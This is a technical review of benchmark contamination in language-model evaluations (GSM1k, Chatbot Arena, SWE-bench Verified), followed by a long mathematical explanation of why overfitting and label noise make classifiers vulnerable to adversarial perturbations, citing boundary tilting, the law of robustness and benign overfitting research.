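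**Contamination.** GSM8k is a widely used set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, and kept them private. They checked whether the two sets were equally difficult. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, human solvers finished slightly more of the new problems than the old ones. Two language models from before GSM8k's release did about equally well on both sets.

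Some models of the time scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every size. The leading models dropped little or not at all. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8k test tended to drop more, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, which suggests that they had partly memorised the test. These models had still learned some arithmetic. For example, Phi-2, a small model, dropped by 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

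Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that the site had let a few developers test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Although visitors keep writing new prompts, each score still depends partly on luck, so publishing only the best one favours lucky versions. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting how many versions a developer can test at once. Several of them work at Cohere, which had submitted its own models and ran some private versions for the study.

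They also trained models on data from the site. Increasing that data's share of the training mix from zero to 70% raised the models' win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. This result is harder to classify, because the models may have become better at what the site's visitors ask for, in which case the score misleads only people who read it as a measure of general quality.

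**Faulty questions, made worse by contamination.** SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model must write a fix without seeing the tests that check it. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 after experts had screened the problems, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

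Engineers had reviewed the 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that were not in the task description, such as the exact name of a new function, and others checked for features that were not part of the task. Because the audit covered only these harder problems, the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But the roughly 82 faulty problems alone are 16% of the total. If a model could pass them only with prior knowledge of the benchmark, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

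The leading models had already seen some of the test material. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task text for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning a parameter that the tests required but the task did not, along with the software version that had introduced it. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. The questioning does not measure how much seeing the material raised the models' scores.

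OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination and no model that produced a complete fix word for word. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page tracks results on the older benchmark but labels it "Flawed".

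## How lowering training loss can bring the decision boundary closer to the data

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its answer changes from one class to another. Training can bring this boundary much closer to typical inputs while barely affecting the test error, especially when it removes the last few training errors. An attacker can then change the classifier's answer with a smaller change to the input. The test error does not measure the distance to the boundary, because it depends only on which side of the boundary each test input falls on.

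### Boundary tilting

Suppose every input has two coordinates. The first is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The second is pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A linear classifier with weights (w₁, w₂) computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts the class from its sign. The distance from an input to the boundary is the absolute value of its score divided by the length of the weight vector, √(w₁² + w₂²).

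With weights (1, 0), a typical input lies at distance 1 from the boundary. With weights (1, 50), its score still has a magnitude of about 1, but the weight vector is 50 times longer, so the distance is only about 0.02. The noise in the score now has a standard deviation of 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. The classifier misclassifies an input only when the noise shifts its score by more than two standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens 2.3% of the time.

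| Weights | Distance from a typical input to the boundary | Ordinary error |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0% |
| (1, 10) | 0.10 | below 10⁻²⁰ |
| (1, 25) | 0.04 | 0.003% |
| (1, 50) | 0.02 | 2.3% |
| (1, 100) | 0.01 | 16% |

With weights (1, 25), the boundary is 25 times closer to the data than it needs to be, but the classifier would probably make no mistakes on a test set of 10,000 inputs.

A single atypical training example is enough to bring the boundary closer to the data. Suppose a +1 example lies at (−0.4, 0.02). Weights (1, 0) give it a score of −0.4 and misclassify it. Weights (1, 25) give it a score of −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1 and classify it correctly. The training error falls to zero, but every typical input is now 0.04 from the boundary. Fitting an example at (−1, 0.02) mislabelled as +1 would require a second weight above 50 if the first stayed at 1.

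Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, named this mechanism. They compare each linear classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, whose boundary lies halfway between the average pictures of the two classes. If θ is the angle between the two weight vectors, the average distance from the boundary to the two class averages is

half the distance between the class averages × cos θ

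Tilting the boundary therefore brings it closer to the data, and reduces accuracy only slightly if the data hardly vary in the direction of the tilt. In one of the paper's calculations, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and a millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the classifier's answers, but leaves the boundary about a sixth as far from the data.

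In their main experiment, they trained linear support vector machines on handwritten 3s and 7s at seven strengths of regularisation, each ten times weaker than the one before. Training penalises examples that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The angle grew steadily from 4° at the strongest setting to 83° at the weakest, which by the formula shrinks the average distance to about an eighth.

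Test error was lowest at the fourth setting. Up to that point, tilting made the classifier more vulnerable but also improved its predictions on new digits. At the three weakest settings, the training error approached zero while the test error rose. The classifier was relying on low-variance directions, and its weights looked like random noise. It never tilted along directions with no variance, because doing so could not improve the fit.

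A second experiment used artificial images with a noisy left half and a right half that was all black or all white. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, so that no classifier could have a true error below 2.5%. Removing regularisation reduced the training error from 2.2% to zero and increased the angle from 3° to 87°. Maximising the boundary's distance from the closest training example had brought the boundary about 20 times closer to the average one.

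### Why a penalty on the weights helps, and when it doesn't

*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (Tanay and Griffin, 2018) explains the effect of regularisation through the scale of the classifier's scores. Large weights produce large scores, which give most correctly classified examples a loss of almost zero. The average loss then depends almost entirely on the examples that the classifier still gets wrong, and training tilts the boundary to reduce those mistakes. If a penalty keeps the weights small enough, the loss on every example falls steadily with its distance from the boundary, so minimising the average loss pushes the boundary away from the data as a whole.

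In the two-axis example, the tilted weights (1, 25) have a squared length of 626, against 1 for the upright ones, so even a mild penalty on squared length would rule them out. But the penalty depends on the units of the coordinates. Multiplying the second coordinate by 100 gives the noise a standard deviation of 1, and the same tilted boundary then needs weights of only (1, 0.25). Their squared length is 1.06, so the penalty has little effect on them.

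Tanay and Griffin found this problem with two standard ways of preparing data. Rescaling each pixel to the same variance and tuning the regularisation for the best performance gave a test error of 1.2% and an angle of 85°. Whitening, which rescales every principal component to the same variance, gave a test error of 1.5% and an angle of almost exactly 90°. Changing a digit by a Euclidean distance of around 10⁻¹⁸ was then enough to reverse its classification. Rounding errors had left a tiny amount of variance in directions that should have had none, and whitening had magnified it. Choosing the regularisation by test error did not prevent this, because the classifier performed very well on ordinary digits.

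The 2018 article extends the idea to LeNet, a small convolutional network for digits. Raising the weight decay a thousandfold lowered its test error from 1.6% to 1.2%, and the adversarial changes needed to fool it became larger and more recognisable to a person. The comparison of adversarial changes was visual, used one example of each digit, and did not measure robust error. Tanay and Griffin also report that weight decay helped less as models became more nonlinear. They had earlier suggested that a curved version of tilting makes deep networks vulnerable, but this remained a hypothesis.

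### How far a small change can raise the loss

In a deep network the boundary is curved, and finding the exact distance to it is hard. The slope of the loss with respect to the input is much easier to compute. Let g₁, …, g_d be the slopes for the d pixels, which together form the input gradient. For a small change δ,

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

An attacker with a perturbation budget of ε wants to make the added sum as large as possible. If the budget is in the maximum norm, the best choice is to move every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, which adds ε × (|g₁| + … + |g_d|). If it is in the Euclidean norm, the best choice is to move along the gradient itself, which adds ε × √(g₁² + … + g_d²). For any norm,

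rise in loss ≈ ε × dual norm of the input gradient

where the dual norm is simply the largest sum that a change of size 1 can produce. The sum of absolute values is the dual of the maximum norm, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual.

If a digit image has 784 pixels and the loss has a slope of 0.01 at each, an attack that can change each pixel by up to 0.1 (a maximum-norm limit) raises the loss by about 0.78. If each pixel moved by 0.1 in a random direction instead, the effects would mostly cancel, and the loss would typically change by about 0.03. This is why a classifier can be stable under random noise and still be easy to attack.

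For a linear classifier with cross-entropy loss, the input gradient has length (1 − p) × ‖w‖, where p is the probability given to the correct label and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. At a typical point in the two-axis example, p is 0.73. Multiplying the gradient length by a Euclidean budget of 0.02 gives an estimated rise in loss of 0.005 with weights (1, 0) and 0.27 with weights (1, 50). The actual rise in the second case is 0.38, because the loss gets steeper as the score falls.

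The formula also suggests why gradients can differ between training and test examples. As the training loss falls, p approaches 1 on the training examples and their gradients shrink, but on a test example that the model gets wrong, p is small and the gradient is nearly as long as w, which keeps growing.

A large loss gradient does not always mean that the decision boundary is close to the data. Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the gradient but leaves the boundary where it was. It is therefore worth measuring how many of the model's predictions an attack changes, as well as how far it raises the loss.

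### Training past the lowest test loss

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, measured both during training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels per side to up to 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, then trained networks with eight convolutional layers, with and without adversarial training. They attacked the networks with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that increases the loss while staying within the perturbation budget. The budget was 0.08% of the pixel range in the maximum norm, about one-fortieth of the usual 8/255.

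On the largest images, with little or no adversarial training, the test loss began to rise after about 40 to 50 epochs while the test error kept falling. Vulnerability, the share of held-out photographs on which the attack could change the network's answer, rose along with the test loss. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared the 20 epochs where test loss was lowest with the last 20 epochs, and found that the extra training could improve accuracy on ordinary photographs but made the networks considerably more vulnerable.

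The input gradients increased greatly as the network gained its last few points of accuracy. Growing scores alone could not have caused the rise in vulnerability. After roughly the first 50 epochs, the gradients shrank on the training photographs but grew on the test photographs. A developer who checked the gradients only on the training set would have concluded that the network was becoming more stable.

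Early stopping at the lowest test loss would have limited the vulnerability, but stopping at the lowest test error would have kept the more vulnerable network, because it had not overfitted by that measure.

Overfitting explains only part of adversarial vulnerability. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that many standard networks have large input gradients with random weights, before any training. If an attack can change each pixel by up to a fixed amount, the predicted damage grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so enlarging a photograph from 32 to 256 pixels per side makes the damage eight times greater. Trained networks followed a similar pattern, although their accuracy on unaltered images did not depend on image size. Strong adversarial training weakened and eventually removed the effect, but it also reduced accuracy.

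### When cross-entropy leaves a narrow margin

The surrogate loss can also bring the boundary close to the data when there is no noise to fit. In a linear model, gradient descent on cross-entropy eventually maximises a margin, but Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, point out that this margin is not the distance in the input space. Gradient descent treats the bias b, the constant added to every score, as one more weight. It therefore converges to the direction that minimises ‖w‖² + b² while giving each example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, whereas the widest possible margin in the input space requires minimising ‖w‖² alone.

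Suppose the two classes sit at 19 and 21 on the first axis, and every example has a second coordinate of exactly 1.

| Weights | Bias | Scores of the two classes | ‖w‖² + b² | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −20 | −1 and +1 | 401 | 1 |
| (1, −10) | −10 | −1 and +1 | 201 | 0.1 |

Gradient descent converges to the direction in the second row because splitting the offset of −20 between the bias and the second weight makes the total smaller. Both boundaries classify every example correctly, and would do the same for new examples of the same kind. But with the second row's boundary, an attacker can cause a misclassification by changing the second coordinate by just over 0.1.

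The general result covers examples that share fixed coordinates Δ₁, Δ₂, … along several directions. If γ is the widest possible margin and B is the learned bias, with the weights scaled as in the table, then

margin from cross-entropy ≤ 1 / √(1/γ² + B² × (Δ₁² + Δ₂² + …))

In the example, this gives 1/√(1 + 100), or about 0.1. Subtracting each coordinate's average before training would remove the problem in this case, because the second coordinate would become zero. In a deep network, the final linear layer receives features computed by earlier layers. Nar and colleagues found that these features often occupy very few dimensions, in one network only two of the 84 available.

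They then trained a four-layer network to tell planes from horses in CIFAR-10, once with cross-entropy and once with a new loss. The new loss takes pairs of examples from opposite classes and penalises the squared difference between their score gap and 1. Both networks had zero training error and similar test accuracy, 93.65% with cross-entropy and 94.65% with the new loss. Projected gradient descent could fool the cross-entropy network with small changes to the training and test photographs, but needed much larger changes to fool the network trained with the new loss.

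This experiment does not isolate cross-entropy as the cause. A pairwise loss with the same logarithmic form as cross-entropy did not produce a wide margin in the input space, so comparing pairs alone was not enough. Nar and colleagues suggest that squared error may favour smoother features. They also expect other well-known losses to leave poor margins when the features span few dimensions. They tested the new loss against two standard attacks, but not against attacks tailored to it.

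### The law of robustness

The Lipschitz constant L measures how smooth a model is when it fits noisy labels. It is the model's steepest slope anywhere, so moving an input by a distance r changes the output by at most Lr. The output can therefore go from +1 to −1 only over a distance of at least 2/L, so a small L guarantees some robustness.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower limit on L for models that fit noise. Let n be the number of examples, d the number of input dimensions, p the number of parameters and σ² the variance of the label noise. If the average squared error on the training set is below σ² by an amount a, then with high probability

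L ≥ about (a/σ) × √(nd/p)

where "about" hides a constant and logarithmic factors. Fitting n labels exactly takes roughly n parameters. With that many, the steepest slope must be of order √d. Keeping it constant as the problem grows takes roughly nd parameters, or d times as many. For the 60,000 MNIST training digits with 784 pixels each, that is about 47 million instead of 60,000.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

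- The labels contain some noise, so σ² is above zero.
- The parameters are not extremely large, and changing them slightly changes the function only slightly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. This means that any function with a small L takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, as happens for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere.

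The proof uses the same kind of counting as the finite-class bound. Suppose the labels are +1 or −1 at random. By isoperimetry, a fixed function with slope at most L cannot often be near both values, and for one of them the probability is at most about exp(−d/L²). If both labels are common, the chance that the function fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). For a list of N functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most

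exp(ln N − nd/L²)

A family with p parameters behaves roughly like a finite list of N functions with ln N = p, so a fit is very unlikely unless L² is at least about nd/p. This limit is close to the best possible, because a sum of smooth bumps, one centred on each training example, fits every label with n(d + 1) parameters and a bounded slope. Distilling a large network into a small one does not get around the limit unless the large network is exponentially large.

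The theorem applies only once the training loss falls below the noise level, where further optimisation starts to fit noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that early stopping could therefore avoid the need for a very large model. However, early stopping does not guarantee a smooth model.

Later proofs relax the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the condition on the inputs. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the limit on parameter size for two-layer networks with piecewise-linear activations, though its bound is weaker by one logarithmic factor. Deeper networks still require some limit on parameter size, because Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with huge weights that violate the law. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) covers inputs that satisfy a weaker form of isoperimetry.

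### From steep slopes to robust error

Bubeck and Sellke compared their formula with earlier experiments on adversarially trained digit classifiers, a comparison they call highly speculative. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. Because images of real digits do not fill all 784 dimensions, they assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, for which the formula predicts 1 to 10 million parameters.

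For the full ImageNet collection of 14 million images, they predicted that a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. This suggested that robust ImageNet models might be missing only because nobody had trained a large enough one. The prediction depends heavily on the effective dimension. One estimate they cite puts it at about 40 for ImageNet, which would give roughly 600 million parameters, within the range of the existing networks. They caution that such estimates may not suit their theorem.

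The law also concerns L, the function's steepest slope anywhere, which may occur far from any typical input. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit every training label and still have an exponentially small average squared slope. A function with a large L can therefore have a low robust error.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, address this by studying the average distance from an input to the boundary. This measure also avoids the problem that rescaling a classifier's scores changes L but none of its answers. They consider a finite class of classifiers in which even the best has some true error, and ask what follows if the trained one has a training error clearly below that. Under isoperimetry and some regularity conditions, with p (the logarithm of the number of classifiers) at least n, the average distance is at most of order

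√(p / nd)

With p close to n, this is 1/√d, so a typical input must lie close to the boundary in a high-dimensional problem. A large average distance requires p to be of order nd, as in the original law. The theorem shows that a large model is necessary, but not that one can fit noise and still keep typical inputs far from the boundary, or that training would find one that does. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances and better test accuracy. Neither these experiments nor the older ones on tilting, input gradients and margins included a large modern network, so they do not show how strong the effects are at that scale.

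Robust generalisation is a separate matter. Bubeck and Sellke had called its relation to their law a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take a first step, using squared loss. If an attacker can move each input by up to ρ, the robust training loss of a model with slope at most L is no more than (√(training loss) + Lρ)². Its robust true loss cannot be below the noise level σ². Together these give

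robust generalisation gap ≥ σ² − (√(training loss) + Lρ)²

For example, if σ² is 0.36, the training loss is 0.09 and Lρ is 0.1, the robust training loss is at most 0.16 and the gap is at least 0.20. A smooth model that has fitted noise can therefore look much more robust on its training set than it is on new inputs.

More and colleagues also derive lower bounds on L. For the whole class of smooth functions, L must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d), the same rate as in the earlier law without isoperimetry. For the subset with a small robust loss, the bound also depends on ρ. The first bound is very weak for images. With n = 60,000 and d = 784, for example, n^(1/d) is only about 1.01. Neither bound includes the number of parameters, so they cannot show whether a larger model would have a lower robust error.

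## Fitting wrong labels and the loss of robustness

A classifier that fits a wrongly labelled training example must give the wrong answer at that point, and usually in a small region around it. If the region is small enough, almost no new example will land inside it, so the test error hardly changes. But an attacker can take an input near the region and change it slightly so that it falls inside. Interpolating label noise can therefore produce a high robust error, which is the error rate under such small changes, even when the test error is low.

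Suppose inputs are spread evenly around a circle of length 1, and all belong to the same class. One training label in a hundred is wrong. The classifier fits every label, but errs only on an arc of length one millionth around each wrongly labelled example. An attacker can move an input by up to 0.01 in either direction.

| Training examples | Wrong labels | Test error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
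| 100 | 1 | 0.0001% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.001% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 87% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 100% |

The classifier errs on an arc around each wrong label, and an attacker can move inputs into that arc from one 20,000 times longer. As the sample grows, these longer arcs soon cover the whole circle.

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, proposed fitting wrong labels as a general mechanism behind adversarial examples. They studied methods that fit every label and still approach the best achievable error as the sample grows. If every input has some chance of being mislabelled, the region where such a classifier disagrees with the best possible one shrinks towards zero probability. But with enough data, part of that region lies within any chosen distance of every input. This would explain why random noise rarely fools a classifier while a directed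 search does so easily.

The regions of error can be very small in high dimensions. Belkin and colleagues consider a d-dimensional triangle with a training example at each corner, one of them mislabelled. Copying the nearest label gives the wrong answer on about 1/d of the triangle, while interpolating linearly between the corners gives the wrong answer on only about 1/2^d. In ten dimensions, these fractions are about 10% and 0.1%.

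### A guarantee for every classifier that fits the noise

The result about nearby errors holds in the limit of unlimited data. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, calculate a sample size that is large enough. They consider two classes, a perturbation budget ρ in any norm, and training labels that are each flipped with probability η. Choose any bounded region of inputs, and let μ be the probability that an input falls in it. The covering number N is the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that together cover the region. If the number of training examples is at least

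(8N / μη) × ln(2N/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the labels has a robust error of at least μ/4. The proof can be sketched in four steps:

1. At least one class has probability μ/2 or more within the region. Call its members 3s.
2. Discard every ball in which the 3s have a probability below μ/4N. There are at most N such balls, so the remaining ones still contain 3s with a total probability of at least μ/4.
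3. For each remaining ball, a random training example has a probability of at least ημ/4N of being a mislabelled 3 inside it. With the required sample size, the chance that any of these balls contains no mislabelled 3 is below δ.
4. The classifier has fitted those labels, so it calls each mislabelled 3 a 7. Any other 3 in the same ball is at most ρ away, so an attacker can move it there.

The theorem applies to any type of classifier, however it was trained. It replaces an earlier theorem from *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?* (Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues, 2021), which required the data to lie in balls of roughly equal probability, each containing a single class.

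This generality makes the required sample large. The circle can be covered by 100 arcs of length 0.01. With 1% label noise and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 660,000 training examples to guarantee a robust error of 25%, whereas about 1,400 would be enough to reach that error in the example.

The region can contain just part of the data. If a tenth of the inputs fall in one clump small enough for a single ball, N is 1, and a sample of a few hundred times 1/η is more than enough. The guaranteed robust error is then only 2.5%, a quarter of the clump's probability.

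### Injected noise in MNIST and CIFAR-10

Sanyal and colleagues first tested the mechanism on an artificial task. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to one of two MNIST images, a 0 or a 1. They then flipped some of the labels and trained a four-layer network. The attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of its range.

The outcome depended on whether the network could distinguish individual examples. When the pixel noise had a variance of 0.1, the examples in each class were so similar that the network could not memorise the wrong labels. Its training error stayed high, while its test error and its error under attack stayed low. With a variance of 0.5, it fitted every label, the test error rose, and the error under attack rose further. The two effects were most clearly separated at a variance of 0.3, where the test error remained very low but the error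 under attack increased rapidly as the network began to memorise wrong labels.

In the network's internal representation, most successful attacks moved a picture close to mislabelled training examples from its own class, which is also consistent with the explanation. By step 20 of training, the network had learned a good boundary but had not yet fitted the wrong labels. There were far fewer adversarial examples then than at step 160, when it had fitted all the wrong labels. Early stopping could therefore reduce vulnerability by ending training before the network memorises them.

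The team repeated the experiment with all the MNIST digits and with three standard networks on CIFAR-10, giving random labels to a varying share of the training pictures. In every case, the error under attack rose much faster than the ordinary test error. For one of the CIFAR-10 networks, Paleka and Sanyal read from the published curves two points where the error under attack was 80%. The attacker needed a budget of 0.004 in the maximum norm to reach that error with 10% label noise, but only 0.001 with 70%.

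Adversarial training reduced memorisation. When Sanyal and colleagues randomised 15% of the MNIST labels, an ordinary network fitted the whole training set, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 training labels, 994 of which were wrong. But randomising 15% of the labels makes several thousand of them wrong, so the adversarially trained network must still have fitted most of the wrong labels.

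Both datasets also contain genuine labelling mistakes. The team found several by eye, and ordinary networks fitted all of them, while adversarially trained networks fitted none. But removing such mistakes is not enough to make a network robust, and Sanyal and colleagues state that networks are much more vulnerable in practice than memorised noise alone would make them.

### Why the theorem does not explain the experiments

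The covering number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In the circle example, an attacker could reach a given wrong label from 2% of all inputs. In a ten-dimensional version with the same budget for each coordinate, that share falls to 0.02^10, or about 10^-17. A robust error of 25% would then require nearly 3 × 10^16 wrong labels.

For MNIST, with 784 pixels and a budget of 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that their theorem would need about 10^784 training examples, but the experiments showed a strong effect with 50,000.

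Real images occupy only a small part of pixel space, so the relevant number of dimensions, k, may be far below the number of pixels. If the theorem explained the two points read from the CIFAR-10 curves, the noise rate needed for a given error would be proportional to (1/ρ)^k. The point with four times the budget ρ had one-seventh the noise rate, so 4^k would equal 7 and k would be about 1.4. This is implausibly low, since photographs vary in at least two ways, so the theorem probably does not explain these points.

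A better proof would not close the gap without further assumptions, because Paleka and Sanyal construct a problem on a high-dimensional sphere in which a classifier can fit a sample of 1.01^d noisy examples and still have robust error close to zero. Random points on such a sphere lie far apart, so a classifier can surround each wrong label with a tiny region of error that hardly any other input can reach with a small perturbation. Label noise does harm in practice because trained networks do not isolate the wrong labels this way.

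They illustrate one possible reason with data that all lie along a line in a plane. Their example classifier errs on T-shaped regions. The foot of each T touches the line at a mislabelled example, and a wide bar lies just above the line, within the attacker's reach. The test error is tiny because the classifier errs on the line only at the feet, but an attacker can push any input under a bar up into the region of error. If the bars are wide, a sample of around 1/η examples, which contains only a few wrong labels, is enough to cause a high robust error. Another classifier could fit the same labels with tiny intervals on the line and remain robust.

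Neural networks may behave more like the first classifier, because their outputs tend to change smoothly as an input moves away from the data. Paleka and Sanyal offer the T-shapes only as an illustration. They conjecture, but do not prove, that for networks with one hidden layer the necessary sample size grows as a power of the dimension and the number of hidden units instead of exponentially.

### Mistakes made by people

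In these experiments, the wrong labels were assigned to training pictures at random. Paleka and Sanyal show that an adversary who chooses which pictures to mislabel has only a limited advantage. If the adversary can cause a substantial robust error, random label noise at the same rate will cause at least half that error, given twice the perturbation budget and a training set larger by a logarithmic factor.

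Human labelling mistakes harm robustness less than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which each picture's label was the majority choice of three annotators. About 9% of these labels were wrong for CIFAR-10 and about 40% for CIFAR-100. They trained 34-layer networks until the networks fitted these labels, then did the same with random errors at the same rates and with the original labels. On both datasets, the human mistakes led to fewer errors under attack than the random ones. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted the human mistakes was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

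This is probably because people mislabel unusual pictures. A mislabelled picture of a typical cat is close to many other cat pictures, which an attacker can alter slightly to get the same wrong label, while a mislabelled picture of an unusual cat has few such neighbours. Paleka and Sanyal compared pictures by their memorisation score, which measures how much the loss on a picture rises when it is left out of training, and found that pictures mislabelled by annotators had higher scores. They also constructed a dataset with a few dense groups and many sparse ones. Random label noise makes every classifier that interpolates this dataset vulnerable, but if the same number of errors falls only on the sparse groups, a classifier can fit them and remain almost fully robust.

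The experiments with random labels therefore overstate how much wrong labels contribute to the vulnerability of ordinary image classifiers. As many as 9% of labels can be wrong with hardly any loss of robustness, so the noise rate alone does not determine the damage.

### Harm from an exact fit without noise

For models that predict a number, researchers can calculate more precisely how much a close fit reduces robustness. They use the adversarial risk, which is the expected squared difference between the true value at an input and the model's prediction after an attacker has moved that input by up to a fixed distance. This measure excludes noise in the test labels.

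*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) studies linear regression with correct labels and more input variables than examples. The variables are independent and normally distributed. The attacker may move an example only in directions that leave its true value unchanged, so a model with the true weights would have an adversarial risk of zero.

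They split the error in the weights into two parts. The parallel error measures how far the model underestimates or overestimates the true weight vector along that vector's direction. The orthogonal error is the squared length of the weights that the model puts on directions with no effect on the true value. Both parts count equally towards the error on ordinary test examples, but the attacker can exploit only the orthogonal part. The table applies their formula to four inputs per example, a true weight vector of length 1 and a Euclidean budget of 0.4.

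| Ridge penalty | Parallel error | Orthogonal error | Ordinary error | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact fit) | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Always predict 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The exact fit has the lowest ordinary error, but under attack it does slightly worse than a model that ignores its inputs. A ridge penalty removes orthogonal error faster than it adds parallel error, which raises ordinary error but lowers adversarial risk. The examples cannot determine all the weights, so even with perfect labels an exact fit puts some weight in the wrong directions.

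Donhauser and colleagues find that early stopping and a ridge penalty each give a similar benefit for linear classifiers trained on perturbed inputs. They also trained shallow networks to separate 1s from 3s in a cleaned version of MNIST. Early stopping again gave higher robust accuracy than training to convergence, although hardly any wrong labels remained. The calculations are for linear models with inputs that vary equally in every direction, and the gains in the table are small.

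### Benign overfitting with growing adversarial risk

Noise can do much more damage, even when the overfitting is benign by ordinary standards. In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) analyse the minimum-norm solution under the conditions that Bartlett and his co-authors found for benign overfitting. As the sample grows, the solution's ordinary error approaches the best achievable, but its adversarial risk grows without limit for any fixed perturbation size.

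The earlier example with 10,000 useless inputs shows why. The minimum-norm fit to its 100 noisy examples predicted as well as a regression on the ten useful inputs alone. But an attacker with a Euclidean budget α can shift a linear model's prediction by α times the length of its weight vector, and the two models' weight vectors differ greatly in length. The approximate figures below are for a budget of 0.5.

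| Model | Squared length of weights | Ordinary error above the noise | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Regression on the ten useful inputs | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.7 |
| Minimum-norm fit to all inputs | 10 | 0.11 | 3.4 |
| Always predict 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Thousands of tiny weights on useless inputs absorb the label noise. Their effects nearly cancel on an ordinary new example, but an attacker can change all of these inputs together so that the effects add up.

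The squared length of these weights is roughly

number of examples × noise variance / total variance of the useless inputs

which here is 100 × 1 / 10 = 10. Benign overfitting requires the total variance of the weak directions to become negligible compared with the number of examples. If the noise variance stays the same, that condition also makes the weight vector grow without limit.

Without noise, the minimum-norm solution is a projection of the true weights, so it is never longer than they are. Hao and Zhang therefore attribute the growing risk to fitting noise. Donhauser and colleagues found that an exact fit is worse than a regularised one even when the labels are correct. The two findings are compatible because the exact fit's adversarial risk stays bounded in this second setting.

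A ridge penalty would shorten the weights, but Hao and Zhang prove that it sometimes cannot keep both the adversarial risk and the ordinary error low. When the input variances and the true weights both decline slowly enough, and the noise is neither too weak nor too strong, any penalty either lets the adversarial risk grow without limit or makes the ordinary error many times larger than that of the minimum-norm fit. That error may still approach zero, but more slowly. If the variances or the weights decline quickly, a model that uses only the first few directions avoids the trade-off.

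Hao and Zhang extend the divergence result to two-layer networks in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, where the network is so wide that its weights hardly change during training and it behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Their proof also requires more input dimensions than examples, and it does not cover networks that learn useful features during training.

### How closely a model fits, and how much data it has

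These results concern particular solutions. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, consider every possible method and show that no exact fit is robust for a broad class of problems. They also let the degree of interpolation vary. A model interpolates to within δ if its prediction for every training example differs from the label by at most δ, so an exact fit has δ = 0.

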